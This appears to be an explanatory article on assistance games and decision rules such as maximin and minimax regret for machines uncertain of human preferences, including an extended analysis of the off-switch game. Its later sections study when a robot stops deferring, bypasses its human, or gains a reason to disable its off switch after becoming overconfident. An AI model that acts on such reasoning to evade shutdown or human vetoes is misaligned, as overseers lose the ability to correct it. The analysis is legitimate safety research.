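# Maximin and Robust Decision Rules for Assistance Games Without a Full Prior over Human Preferences

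## Assistance games, the prior over preferences, and the rules that could replace it

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing what that person wants. The human and the machine act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, which depends on preferences that only the human knows. The machine does well only by serving her, so it has a reason to watch her, ask questions, and hold back when it is unsure. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics use the model to study value alignment, the problem of getting machines to pursue what people want when people are poor at writing it down. For example, if designers reward a cleaning robot for every act of cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely.

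The standard way to handle a machine's uncertainty about a person's preferences is to give the machine a prior, which is a probability distribution over the preferences the person might have, and have it choose whatever does best on average. But it is hard to see where a trustworthy prior over human preferences would come from. Decision theorists have long had rules that require less information. Some are based only on the worst case, and others use a set of distributions when the evidence does not single one out.

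A small example can illustrate all of these rules. A machine tidying an office finds a pile of papers on a desk. The papers are either rubbish (θ1) or important to the person who works there (θ2). Throwing them away is worth 10 to her if they are rubbish and −20 if they matter. Boxing them up is worth 4 or −1, and leaving them is worth 0 either way. If the machine gives θ1 a probability of 0.9, the three options average 7, 3.5 and 0, so it throws the papers away. Whether that is sensible depends almost entirely on where the 0.9 came from.

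### The game, and why a belief is enough to solve it

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the model its usual definition, and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", or CIRL, is still its other name. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out a person's reward function from her behaviour, on the assumption that she behaves optimally and pays no attention to the observer. The cooperative version makes the observer a player. Its parts are:

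- S, the possible states of the world, which both players can see;
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the machine (the "robot" of the literature);
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state given the present state and both actions;
- Θ, the possible values of the preference parameter θ, which only the human observes;
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward, the same for both players;
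- P0(s, θ), the distribution from which the starting state and θ come;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Play begins with a draw from P0. At every step both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the reward. A pair of policies (π^H, π^R) then has the value

J(π^H, π^R) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ) ],

and the best pair is the one that makes J largest. The expectation runs over the draw of θ as well as over ordinary chance, so "best" already means best on average over the prior. Both players also know P0. That second assumption is easy to read past, and a good deal rests on it.

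Problems with two players and private information are in general far harder to solve than problems with one player. CIRL avoids much of this difficulty because the only private information is θ, and only the human has it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow a method from control theory, in which an imagined coordinator sees whatever both players see and gives them instructions before each move. The machine's instruction is an action. The human's is a table that lists an action for each value of θ, and she takes the action listed for hers. The coordinator therefore faces a single-player problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a planner cannot see the full state and keeps track of probabilities over it instead. Each state of this POMDP is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S| · |Θ| of them. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the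 current state and the machine's current belief about θ, so the machine does not need to store the rest of the interaction's history.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the reduction with a kitchen. A human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot does not know which. At each step, each of them adds bread, meat, a tomato or nothing. One coordinator action might be that the human adds bread if she wants the sandwich and a tomato if she wants soup, while the robot adds bread. With four moves each and two recipes, there are 4² · 4 = 64 such actions. With ten recipes, there are more than four million. Malik and colleagues avoid this growth by planning backwards from the end, so that the robot's reply to every human move is already worked out. The planner can then compute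 what a human with a given θ would do and discard every other way of assigning human moves to recipes, which leaves only the robot's four moves to consider. Planning over beliefs still takes a lot of computation.

A second example, from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows how the machine's belief about a person's preferences affects its choice. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She first makes two items herself, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. At that point, the machine's best choice depends only on the mean of its belief about θ. The expected value of 90 paperclips is 90 times that mean, while 50 of each are worth 50 whatever θ is, so the machine specialises in paperclips only when the mean is above 5/9.

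Suppose now that the prior is uniform and that her true θ is 0.51. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A machine that expects people to act as if alone infers from this only that θ is above one half, so it arrives at a mean of 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own work, but a machine that infers she values the two almost equally makes fifty of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as an expert in isolation is not, in general, the human's part of the best pair of policies. She does better to choose actions that teach the machine her preferences, but this works only if she can predict what it will conclude from them, which requires knowing its prior.

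### How a prior can be wrong

When the human acts, the machine updates by Bayes' rule. Its new belief in each θ is proportional to the old belief times the probability that a person with that θ would have acted so:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π^H(a^H | s, θ).

An error can enter through either factor, and it can also enter earlier, in the list of values that θ may take.

If the person's real preferences are missing from Θ, the list of possible preferences, or have prior probability zero, no evidence can make them more probable, because updating multiplies the prior and zero times anything is zero. For example, the papers on the desk might be confidential drafts that should be shredded. A machine that considers only "rubbish" and "they matter" will divide all its probability between the two. Further observation will tend to make it more confident in whichever fits the person's behaviour better, without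 revealing that both are false.

A hypothesis can also be on the list but have too little weight. The human's behaviour often corrects this quickly, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives a simple case where it cannot. A human and a robot are building a shape from four blocks and have placed two, one on top of the other. One possible goal needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The robot is "literal", meaning that it interprets each move as that of an expert working alone.

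If the human wants both blocks at the side, she has only one sensible move. But a person with the other goal might also start at the side, since for her the order makes no difference, and the robot gives that move a probability of one half. Starting from a belief b in the both-at-the-side goal, the robot that sees her place a block at the side therefore moves to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

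This is below one half whenever b is below one third, and the robot then puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape. Her only other move is to place her block on top, but then the robot completes the same wrong shape by adding the one at the side. Making the robot's model of her more rational does not help, because the formula above is already the limit for a perfectly rational expert. She therefore cannot steer the robot to the true goal, even though it was on the list with a probability of perhaps 30%.

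The remaining source of error is the model of the human, π^H. In the original formulation, the robot's policy is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Malik and colleagues relaxed this, so that the robot can plan for any human whose choices depend in a known way on the values of her options. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the action's value to her and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. This is more realistic, but the model must still be right, because a wrong one makes the robot misinterpret behavior that would otherwise be good evidence of her preferences.

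In the desk example, suppose the machine starts with a belief of 0.9 that the papers are rubbish, then sees the person walk past the pile three times without touching it. Under its model, people file papers they care about, so each pass is twice as likely if the papers are rubbish. Its odds rise from 9 to 1 to 72 to 1, which puts its belief in "rubbish" at 0.986. But this person keeps whatever she is working on within reach, so each pass is actually twice as likely if the papers matter. The correct belief after the three passes is 0.53, and at that level boxing the papers up is the better choice. The observations have made the machine's belief less accurate, and it cannot detect the error from its posterior alone.

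### How far the prior-based approach has come

The standard approach has still produced working systems. For years, its experiments used small grids with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without being told which house. The grid is 11 by 10 by 10, each cell can hold one of ten block types, and the number of possible goals exceeds 10^400. A correct placement or removal earns one point, and an incorrect one loses a point.

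Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm, failed at this. Even after the researchers adjusted its rewards and training signal, it built only about 7% of the house. They think this is because most placements early in training are mistakes, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network has two extra outputs: a prediction of the human's next action, and a probability for each type of block in every cell of the grid. The second output is the assistant's posterior over θ, which the network learns from examples because computing it exactly over 10^400 houses is infeasible. The search then uses both predictions to plan.

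With a simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158, and the pair finished more of the house than the human did alone. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared it, with real participants, to an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, roughly as developers first fine-tune chatbots. Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero would often remove the others of the same kind.

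This is strong evidence that a machine can plan under a belief about an enormous number of goals, but much weaker evidence about the prior. The goals came from a collection of houses, some used for training and some held back for testing. The tests therefore show that the assistant copes with a house it has not seen, but not what it would do for a player who wanted a bridge. The learned belief also drifted towards the houses the network had seen most recently, so the researchers added a penalty to hold it steady. In their sketch of how the method might train language-model assistants, the prior would again be a collection, this time of written descriptions of tasks that people might want done.

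The experiments are more informative about the model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well eight such models predicted the actions of real players, measured by cross-entropy (lower is better). Two models that pursued the goal as well as they could scored about 12 and 7, while models that had learned from recordings of people scored about 2. The two goal-pursuing models also built too fast, finishing over 95% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real players. The model that produced the best assistants combined imitation with some planning. These results suggest that the early theory's assumption of near-optimal humans gives a poor likelihood for Bayes' rule, at least for people building houses. However, the recordings used for the better models came from only five people over 18 sessions.

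Lazarski and Fisac use theory alone to fix their block-building robot. The robot now assumes that the human knows her partner is literal-minded and picks whichever move will get the best response from that partner, rather than assuming an expert who ignores it. A person who wants one block at the side and one on top then has a reason to start at the top, because the literal robot is certain to complete that correctly. If she starts at the side, she must want both blocks there. The robot's belief in that goal rises to 100% after this single move, whether it started at 30% or 1%. One round of such reasoning gives the optimal solution to the whole game under action-separability, which means that every goal has such a signal and the human can send it without loss. The computation grows only with the number of goals times the number of human and robot moves.

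This makes the prior harmless only under strict conditions. The starting belief must be above zero, and both players must know it, because the human uses it to predict the literal robot. The result also holds only in the limit of a fully rational human. When the starting belief is below one third, the human's two moves would give her the same reward if the literal robot always took its best option. The signal is therefore faint, because she prefers one move only for the small chance that the robot makes a mistake. The more reliable she thinks the literal robot is, the more reliable she must be herself, and this requirement grows exponentially. People stacking blocks may not notice such a small difference in reward.

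### Rules that ask for less than a prior

Let V(π, θ) be the value of policy π to a person with preferences θ. The standard solution maximises the average of V under the prior. The alternatives combine the same values differently. The results for the desk are as follows.

| Action | Papers are rubbish (θ1) | Papers matter (θ2) | Average at 0.9 on θ1 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
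| Throw away | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 | 20 |
| Box up | 4 | −1 | 3.5 | −1 | 6 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Maximin chooses the policy with the best worst case. It maximises, over π, the minimum of V(π, θ) over all θ in an uncertainty set, which lists possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Under this rule, the machine leaves the papers alone. Abraham Wald established the rule in statistics. He stated it in terms of losses, so his version minimises the maximum loss and is called minimax. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considers an experimenter who knows only that the true distribution of her data belongs to some class. If she had a prior over that class, she could minimise her average risk, which he calls a Bayes solution. He observes that in many problems no such prior exists, or the experimenter does not know it. In those cases, minimising the maximum risk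 seemed to him, in general, reasonable. A designer who cannot say how likely various human preferences are is in much the same position.

Maximin guarantees that the person is no worse off than if the machine had left her desk alone, provided that her preferences are on the list. But if the papers are rubbish, the machine forgoes a gain of 10, and it would also forgo a gain of 10,000, because the best cases do not enter the calculation. The choice also depends on which outcome counts as zero. Subtracting 30 from every payoff in the θ1 column changes nothing about what a person with those preferences would want done, but the three worst cases become −20, −26 and −30, and maximin now selects throwing the papers away. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to say what the payoffs are measured from, which here is the untouched desk.

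The worst case here is over hypotheses about one person, at most one of which is true. The egalitarian criterion has the same mathematical form, but it concerns fairness to the worst-off of many people, all of whom exist. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) lists that criterion among the ways to combine the rewards of several humans.

Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret is V*(θ) − V(π, θ), the gap between what the machine could have achieved had it known θ and what the policy achieves. The usual citation for the rule is Leonard Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a response to Wald's book. In the desk example, the largest regret is 20 for throwing the papers away, 10 for leaving them and 6 for boxing them, so the machine boxes them. Leaving them carries regret because a needless mess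 also counts as a failure. Adding a constant to a column shifts every policy's value by the same amount, including the best policy's, so regret doesn't depend on where the column's zero is set.

The machine can lower its maximum expected regret further by choosing at random. If it boxes the papers with probability 0.8 and throws them away with probability 0.2, its expected regret is 0.8 · 6 = 4.8 if they are rubbish and 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 20 = 4.8 if they matter. No policy has a smaller maximum. But this is an average, and the machine still has a one in five chance of throwing the papers away, with a regret of 20 if they matter.

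Under minimax regret, unlike maximin, adding an option that is not chosen can change the choice among the others. Suppose the machine has a fourth action, sorting the papers into a filing cabinet, worth 12 if they matter and −15 if they are rubbish. The largest regret of filing is 25, so the machine will not choose it. But the best possible result under θ2 has risen from 0 to 12, which raises the largest regret of boxing to 13 and that of leaving to 12. If the machine cannot randomize, it now leaves the papers on the desk, even though the added option provides no evidence about whether they matter.

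4.8 is also the lowest expected regret achievable under the least favourable prior, the one for which the best achievable result is worst. This prior gives "rubbish" a probability of 0.76. Throwing away then has an expected regret of 20 · 0.24 = 4.8, boxing has 6 · 0.76 + 0.24 = 4.8, and leaving has 7.6. Under every other prior, some action has an expected regret below 4.8. Wald showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution is also a Bayes solution for a least favourable prior. He also gives a quick test: a best reply to a prior is minimax if its maximum risk equals its average risk under that prior. The 80/20 mixture passes this test. According to the University of St Andrews history of mathematics archive, both the minimax principle and the least favourable prior go back to Wald's first paper on decision problems, before the war. Maximin on payoffs has its own least favourable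 priors, which are all those that give "rubbish" a probability of 0.2 or less. Under these priors, no action has a higher expected payoff than leaving the desk alone.

A machine with a worst-case rule therefore behaves as if it had a prior, which it takes from the payoffs. This is the basis of the main complaint against such rules. If the value of throwing away real rubbish rises from 10 to 30, the least favourable prior for regret falls from 0.76 to 0.42. The machine acts as though the papers had become more likely to matter, although only the benefit of throwing away rubbish has changed. Savage himself had given up on the approach by the time of *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), which puts minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the frequentist school. He thinks that carefully studying admissible rules, those that no other rule beats everywhere, leads almost inevitably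 back to personal probabilities.

This argument has force for a statistician with opinions of her own. It has less force for a machine that acts on somebody else's preferences, because the machine's "personal" probabilities are whatever its designers supply, and the problem here is what to do when they have no good ones to supply. The argument does show that a worst-case rule can offer a cautious default, but that default is not evidence about what the person prefers.

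Designers usually know something about human preferences, but not enough to choose a single prior. They can instead use a credal set, which contains the distributions that the evidence leaves open. The maximin rule then chooses the policy whose lowest expected value over the set is highest. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) derives this rule from conditions on preferences between acts, where an act fixes an outcome for each state of the world. Most of the conditions are standard. One is a weakened independence condition, which says that mixing two acts in the same proportion with the same *constant* act, whose outcome does not depend on the state, must not reverse the order between them. Another is uncertainty aversion, which says that someone indifferent between two acts must like a mixture of them at least as much as either, since mixing can hedge.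 Anyone whose preferences meet all the conditions chooses as if maximizing minimum expected utility over a closed, convex set of priors. That set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all acts.

The rule reduces to maximizing expected value when the set contains a single distribution, and to plain maximin when it contains every distribution. Between these extremes it can be only mildly cautious. Suppose evidence from past offices supports a probability of "rubbish" between 0.5 and 0.95. No action here does worse when the papers are more likely to be rubbish, so each action's lowest expected value is at 0.5. Those values are −5 for throwing the papers away, 1.5 for boxing them and 0 for leaving them, so the machine boxes them.

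Only part of that choice depends on caution. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper that builds on Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, calls a preference "objectively rational" if it holds under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if it holds when each action is judged by its worst prior. Boxing beats leaving at any probability above 0.2, and so throughout the range, which means nobody who accepts the range could object to that preference. Boxing beats throwing away only up to 0.76. Someone who puts the probability near the top of the range could reasonably throw the papers away, and the machine keeps them only because it judges each action by its worst prior. The theorem doesn't determine how wide the range should be, because it derives the set of priors from a person's existing preferences, and a newly built machine has none.

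With a set of priors, the machine also has to update every distribution in the set at each step, rather than a single posterior as in the standard game. The distribution that looks worst can change as evidence comes in, so a plan that was best at the start may no longer look best halfway through.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) keeps the prior but changes how the machine uses it. The machine chooses the policy with the highest average outcome over a given fraction of cases, taken from the worst up. Under the 0.9 prior, the worst 10% of cases are exactly those in which the papers matter, so the machine leaves them where they are. In the worst 20%, the papers matter in half the cases. Binning them then averages −5, boxing them 1.5 and leaving them 0, so the machine boxes them. Over all cases, CVaR is the same as expected value, and the machine bins the papers. Raising the fraction therefore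 moves the machine from near-maximin to no caution, with a switch from leaving to boxing at 12.5% and from boxing to binning at about 42%.

The figures for the worst 20% match those for the credal set because averaging over the worst fraction α of cases gives the same answer as taking the lowest expected value over all distributions that raise no hypothesis above 1/α times its prior probability. At 20% the factor is five, so the probability of "they matter" can rise from 0.1 to 0.5. CVaR therefore also hedges against a prior whose weights are wrong by a bounded factor, which is some help to a designer who trusts her numbers only roughly. It does nothing for a hypothesis with a prior of zero, since five times zero is zero. Maximin and minimax regret are likewise computed only over the listed preferences. If the papers should have been shredded and nobody thought of that, all of these rules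 will still choose among the bin, the box and the desk.

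## The off-switch game when the robot has no prior

In the desk example, the machine had to decide alone, although the person who worked there could have told it the answer. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a very simple assistance game in which a robot can leave the decision to the human. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot reach the goal while off. The researchers wanted to know whether a robot that is unsure what its human wants would have a reason to leave the switch working.

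The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. She knows U and the robot does not. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing her, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- announce the action and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

Waiting is what deference means in this game. She can only approve or veto, unlike a mentor who takes over the controls.

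Write π(U) for the probability that she lets the action go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of its better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}.

A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), and the incentive becomes

Δ = min{ E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)] }.

The first term is the average benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the average harm it would do by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than switching off or acting. It is strictly better than both if the robot assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it doing harm.

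Suppose a robot proposes to wipe an old computer so somebody else can use it. This is worth 10 to the owner if she no longer cares about the files on it, and −100 if she does. If the robot gives the first case a probability of 0.9, acting averages −1, switching off 0, and waiting for her decision 9. At 0.99, acting averages 8.9 and waiting 9.9, so waiting is still better even though the robot is nearly sure she no longer cares about the files.

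The result depends on the robot treating her decision as evidence about U. If it treated the switch as a random event unrelated to U, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. Standard planning methods replace an uncertain reward with its average, which is harmless as long as the agent can learn nothing more about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this condition fails when someone who knows U controls the off switch.

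### A perfect human makes the prior unnecessary

If the human is perfectly rational, waiting yields max(U, 0) for every value of U, not only on average. The robot always does at least as well by waiting as it would by acting or switching off. So a robot that has only a list of possible values of U, with no prior over them, can still conclude that deference is never worse.

Waiting has a regret of 0 at every U, because nobody could do better than max(U, 0) even with full knowledge. Minimax regret therefore selects it whenever the list contains both a helpful and a harmful value. Under maximin, if U might be −100, waiting and switching off tie because both have a worst case of 0. A designer can add a tie-break, for example that the robot must reject any option if another is sometimes better and never worse. A little probabilistic information can also break the tie. If every distribution in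 a credal set gives U = 10 a probability of at least 0.1, the lowest expected value of waiting is at least 1, compared with 0 for switching off.

Without such help, any loss from asking breaks the tie the wrong way. If the question takes up time worth 0.01 to the owner, waiting guarantees only −0.01, so a maximin robot switches itself off. Under minimax regret, the robot would still wait if the question took up time worth anything less than 10.

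The argument also requires that she knows U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the robot information that the human lacks, and finds that even robots assisting perfectly rational humans sometimes avoid shutdown in optimal play. For instance, the robot may have found a backup of the files that the owner has forgotten. Her veto would then be reasonable given what she knows but still wrong, so waiting is no longer always at least as good as acting. More communication between the two never lowers the payoff they can expect, but a limited channel can make the robot defer less.

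### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. To study less extreme cases they use the Boltzmann model, under which the human approves the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/k)),

where k is 1/β. She seldom errs when much is at stake and often errs when little is. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

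Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly her approval responds to U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in her vetoes, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if her vetoes were independent of U.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and the particular error curve. Their human makes the right choice with some probability and the wrong one otherwise, and the probability may differ between helpful and harmful actions. They show that the robot then needs only five numbers: the probability that U is at least 0, the average of U when it is and when it is not, and the chance that she chooses correctly in each case. Waiting is worth

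P(U ≥ 0) · P(she is right | U ≥ 0) · E[U | U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0) · P(she is wrong | U < 0) · E[U | U < 0].

(The theorem as printed has the probability that she is right in the second half as well, but the proof beneath it has the correct term.)

Three of those five numbers come from the prior over U. To see what happens without them, suppose the computer's owner errs with probability ε in either case. This example does not come from the papers on the game. Its figures follow from the payoffs if the robot cannot choose at random.

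| Choice | U = 10 | U = −100 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait, ε = 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, ε = 0.05 | 9.5 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Wait, ε = 0.2 | 8 | −20 | −20 | 20 |

At an error rate of 5%, a robot using maximin switches itself off, because switching off yields 0 and waiting yields −5 in the worst case. It would do the same at any error rate above zero. A robot using minimax regret waits, because the largest regret is 5 for waiting, 10 for switching off and 100 for acting. At an error rate of 20%, the largest regret for waiting rises to 20, so the robot using minimax regret also switches itself off.

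If the human errs 5% of the time, a robot with a prior would wait when it gave U = 10 a probability p above 0.345, where the expected utility of waiting, 9.5p − 5(1 − p), turns positive. Above about 0.995 it would wipe the computer without asking, because her mistaken vetoes would lose more expected utility than her correct ones save. Nearly every belief a robot might reasonably hold falls between those two figures, and minimax regret also chooses waiting without needing a prior.

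If the robot can randomise, at 5% it can lower its largest expected regret to 3.45 by waiting with probability 0.69 and switching off otherwise. The least favourable prior gives U = 10 a probability of 0.345, at which a Bayesian robot is indifferent between waiting and switching off. At 20% the best mixture still waits with probability 0.36, so the sudden change from waiting to switching off comes from not letting the robot randomise.

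The limit on her error rate depends on the stakes. Let G be the largest gain on the list and L the size of the largest harm. The largest regret is G for switching off, L for acting, and ε times the larger of the two for waiting. Under minimax regret, the robot therefore waits only while ε is below the smaller stake divided by the larger, which is 10% for the computer. If the worst harm were −10,000, the limit would be 0.1%, and the robot would switch itself off rather than ask an owner who errs once in 500 times. This is safe but wasteful. Large gains are more troubling, because a merely possible benefit can lead the robot to bypass the human. If the wipe were worth either 1,000 or −10 and the error rate were 5%, waiting would have a largest regret of 50 and acting only 10, so the robot would wipe the computer without asking. Under maximin, the robot never does this while any harmful value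 remains on the list.

These results depend heavily on the fixed error rate. With the error curve of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and k = 10, the owner would allow a harmful wipe less than once in 20,000 times, though she would veto a good one 27% of the time. The largest regret of waiting is then 2.7. The expected loss from leaving the choice to such a human is at most about 0.28k, however high the stakes, so a larger possible catastrophe is no longer a reason not to ask her. Under maximin, the robot still switches itself off, because the worst payoff of waiting is about −0.005, which is below 0.

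With the original stakes, letting a bad wipe through also matters more than vetoing a good one. The owner could veto half of all good wipes and the largest regret of waiting would still be 5, provided she let through only 5% of the bad ones. A designer without a prior over U would do best to find out how often people fail to stop harmful actions.

### When the human cannot rank the options

So far the owner has known whether she wants the computer wiped. But she might want both to be generous and to keep her old photographs, without having settled how much of one she would give up for the other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the game to such people and adds a first stage, in which the human sends the robot a list of her choices from pairs or sets of options. The robot learns from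 the list and then carries out a new option x, keeps the status quo o, or defers to the human, who picks between x and o.

In Benavoli and colleagues' version of the game, the robot starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over utility functions, and both players know this distribution. The human's choices contain random errors, which are more likely when two options are close in value. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is always optimal if the human is rational and the robot is uncertain. If she makes errors and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal. If she makes errors and the robot is uncertain, the answer depends on the size of her errors and of the robot's uncertainty. These results agree with the original game, but the robot's uncertainty now comes from an actual learning method.

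In 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy choices to learn from, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility function never deferred. Three approximate methods that tracked uncertainty did defer, and differed little from one another. A robot that keeps only one estimate has no uncertainty by construction, so its failure to defer illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. The result for the approximate methods is more useful, because exact updating takes a lot of computation.

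Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who cannot tell two options apart when their values differ by less than some threshold, and who may then return both. In that case deferring has two payoffs, each reduced by a small penalty for indecision, and the robot must compare them with the single payoff of its best alternative. One rule lets the robot defer only if the lower payoff is at least as good as the alternative, while the other requires this only of the higher payoff. The first rule is maximin applied to the pair, and its caution makes the robot defer less often, as it did with the fallible owner of the computer.

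A person with several utilities poses a different problem if the robot makes her choose. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that she has two and weighs them against each other, with a weight that varies slightly each time. She may then prefer x today and o tomorrow. They prove that she looks to the robot like someone with a single utility who makes errors, and the apparent errors are larger where her two utilities conflict. A robot without uncertainty would conclude that she is unreliable and stop deferring to her, although she has made no mistake. Developers usually collect preference data for training language models by asking people to pick one of two answers, and Benavoli and colleagues consider this procedure flawed because it can make conflicting utilities look like errors.

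Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let the human say that two options are incomparable, and to have the robot learn several utilities. They show that if the human is rational, no other choice then dominates deferring, whether or not the robot is uncertain. This doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer, because it rejects only options that fail a dominance test and may be left with more than one. Under one test, it rejects an option if another is better on every utility. Under the other, it rejects any option that isn't best on at least one utility. Benavoli and colleagues say that when the utilities conflict, the robot stays undecided and takes no action.

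The choice of test can determine whether the robot keeps the option of waiting. Suppose the two possible values of wiping the computer are treated as two utilities, and the owner errs 5% of the time. All three choices survive the first test, since none beats another on both utilities. Only acting and switching off survive the second, because acting is best when U is 10 and switching off is best when U is −100. The robot discards waiting because it is second best on each, even though it is the obvious compromise. If the set also contained weighted averages of the two utilities, waiting would be best for all those that give U = 10 a weight between 0.345 and 0.995, and the robot would keep it.

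This borrowing stretches the model. In an uncertainty problem, the set contains rival hypotheses, and the owner knows which one is true. Benavoli and colleagues instead have in mind a set of values that she holds all at once, so asking her cannot reveal which is the real one.

Their work therefore does not remove the prior. Some critics argue that machines should use sets of probabilities when they lack the information for exact ones. They reply that a robot can use ordinary Bayesian learning to discover that a person's preferences are incomplete, and that the unrealistic assumption, in their view, is rather that she has a single utility. This is a fair answer about the form of her preferences, but it does not explain where the distribution over utility functions comes from. In an earlier version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), they acknowledge that the shared prior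 is unlikely to hold in real applications, and leave to future research how the results depend on it.

### Whether deference survives learning

The robot defers because the human knows something it does not, so it has less reason to defer as it learns, which a good assistant is supposed to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the incentive to defer shrinks to zero as the variance of the robot's belief does. With a perfect human the incentive never becomes negative, so a robot that has learned everything is indifferent to its off switch. With a fallible human it becomes negative before the robot is certain. At a 5% error rate, the robot stops deferring once the odds that U is 10 pass 190 to 1. If it starts from even odds, and each observation of the owner is twice as likely if she does not care about her files as if she does, eight observations are enough to pass that threshold.

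The robot is right to stop deferring if its confidence is justified. When the odds really are better than 190 to 1, consulting an owner who is wrong one time in twenty makes her worse off on average. But the robot stops deferring even if its confidence is unjustified, and a robot with a wrong model of her behaviour can become that confident after misreading eight observations. It then has a reason to disable the switch in exactly the situation where people want one. The original game also understates the problem, because the owner's decision at the switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

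An uncertainty set has no weights that could drift towards certainty, so as long as it contains −100, minimax regret keeps the robot asking at a 5% error rate, however much evidence points to 10. But the designer must decide when to remove a value. If people sometimes err, no behaviour strictly rules any value out, so the set never shrinks and the robot asks about the ten-thousandth old computer just as it did about the first. If the designer instead removes a value once the evidence against it reaches, say, 1,000 to 1, the robot stops asking after ten of the same observations, compared with eight for the Bayesian robot. The robot will also reach that threshold on evidence it has misread.

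Under minimax regret, the robot may stop asking the human even while harmful values remain possible. Suppose the possible values form a range, which learning has narrowed to between −0.4 and 10. Waiting now has a maximum regret of 0.5 and acting has a maximum regret of 0.4, so the robot acts. Under maximin, the robot never asks the human. It switches itself off while any harmful value remains possible. Once all harmful values have been ruled out, it acts, because asking a fallible human could only lose some of a guaranteed gain.

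A credal set does better, but it too only delays the point at which the robot stops asking. Suppose the lowest probability that the set allows for U = 10 is 0.01, and the robot updates every distribution in the set. If it judges each choice by the distribution that is worst for that choice, it keeps itself switched off until the sixth observation, then asks until the fifteenth, and after that acts without asking. The extra observations are worth little unless the designer uses the time to check the robot's model of the human.

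Designers could also keep the robot from becoming too sure by having it treat its evidence as noisier than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces, which is highest when its uncertainty matches the true posterior. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. Refusing to remove values from an uncertainty set similarly lowers the value the robot produces.

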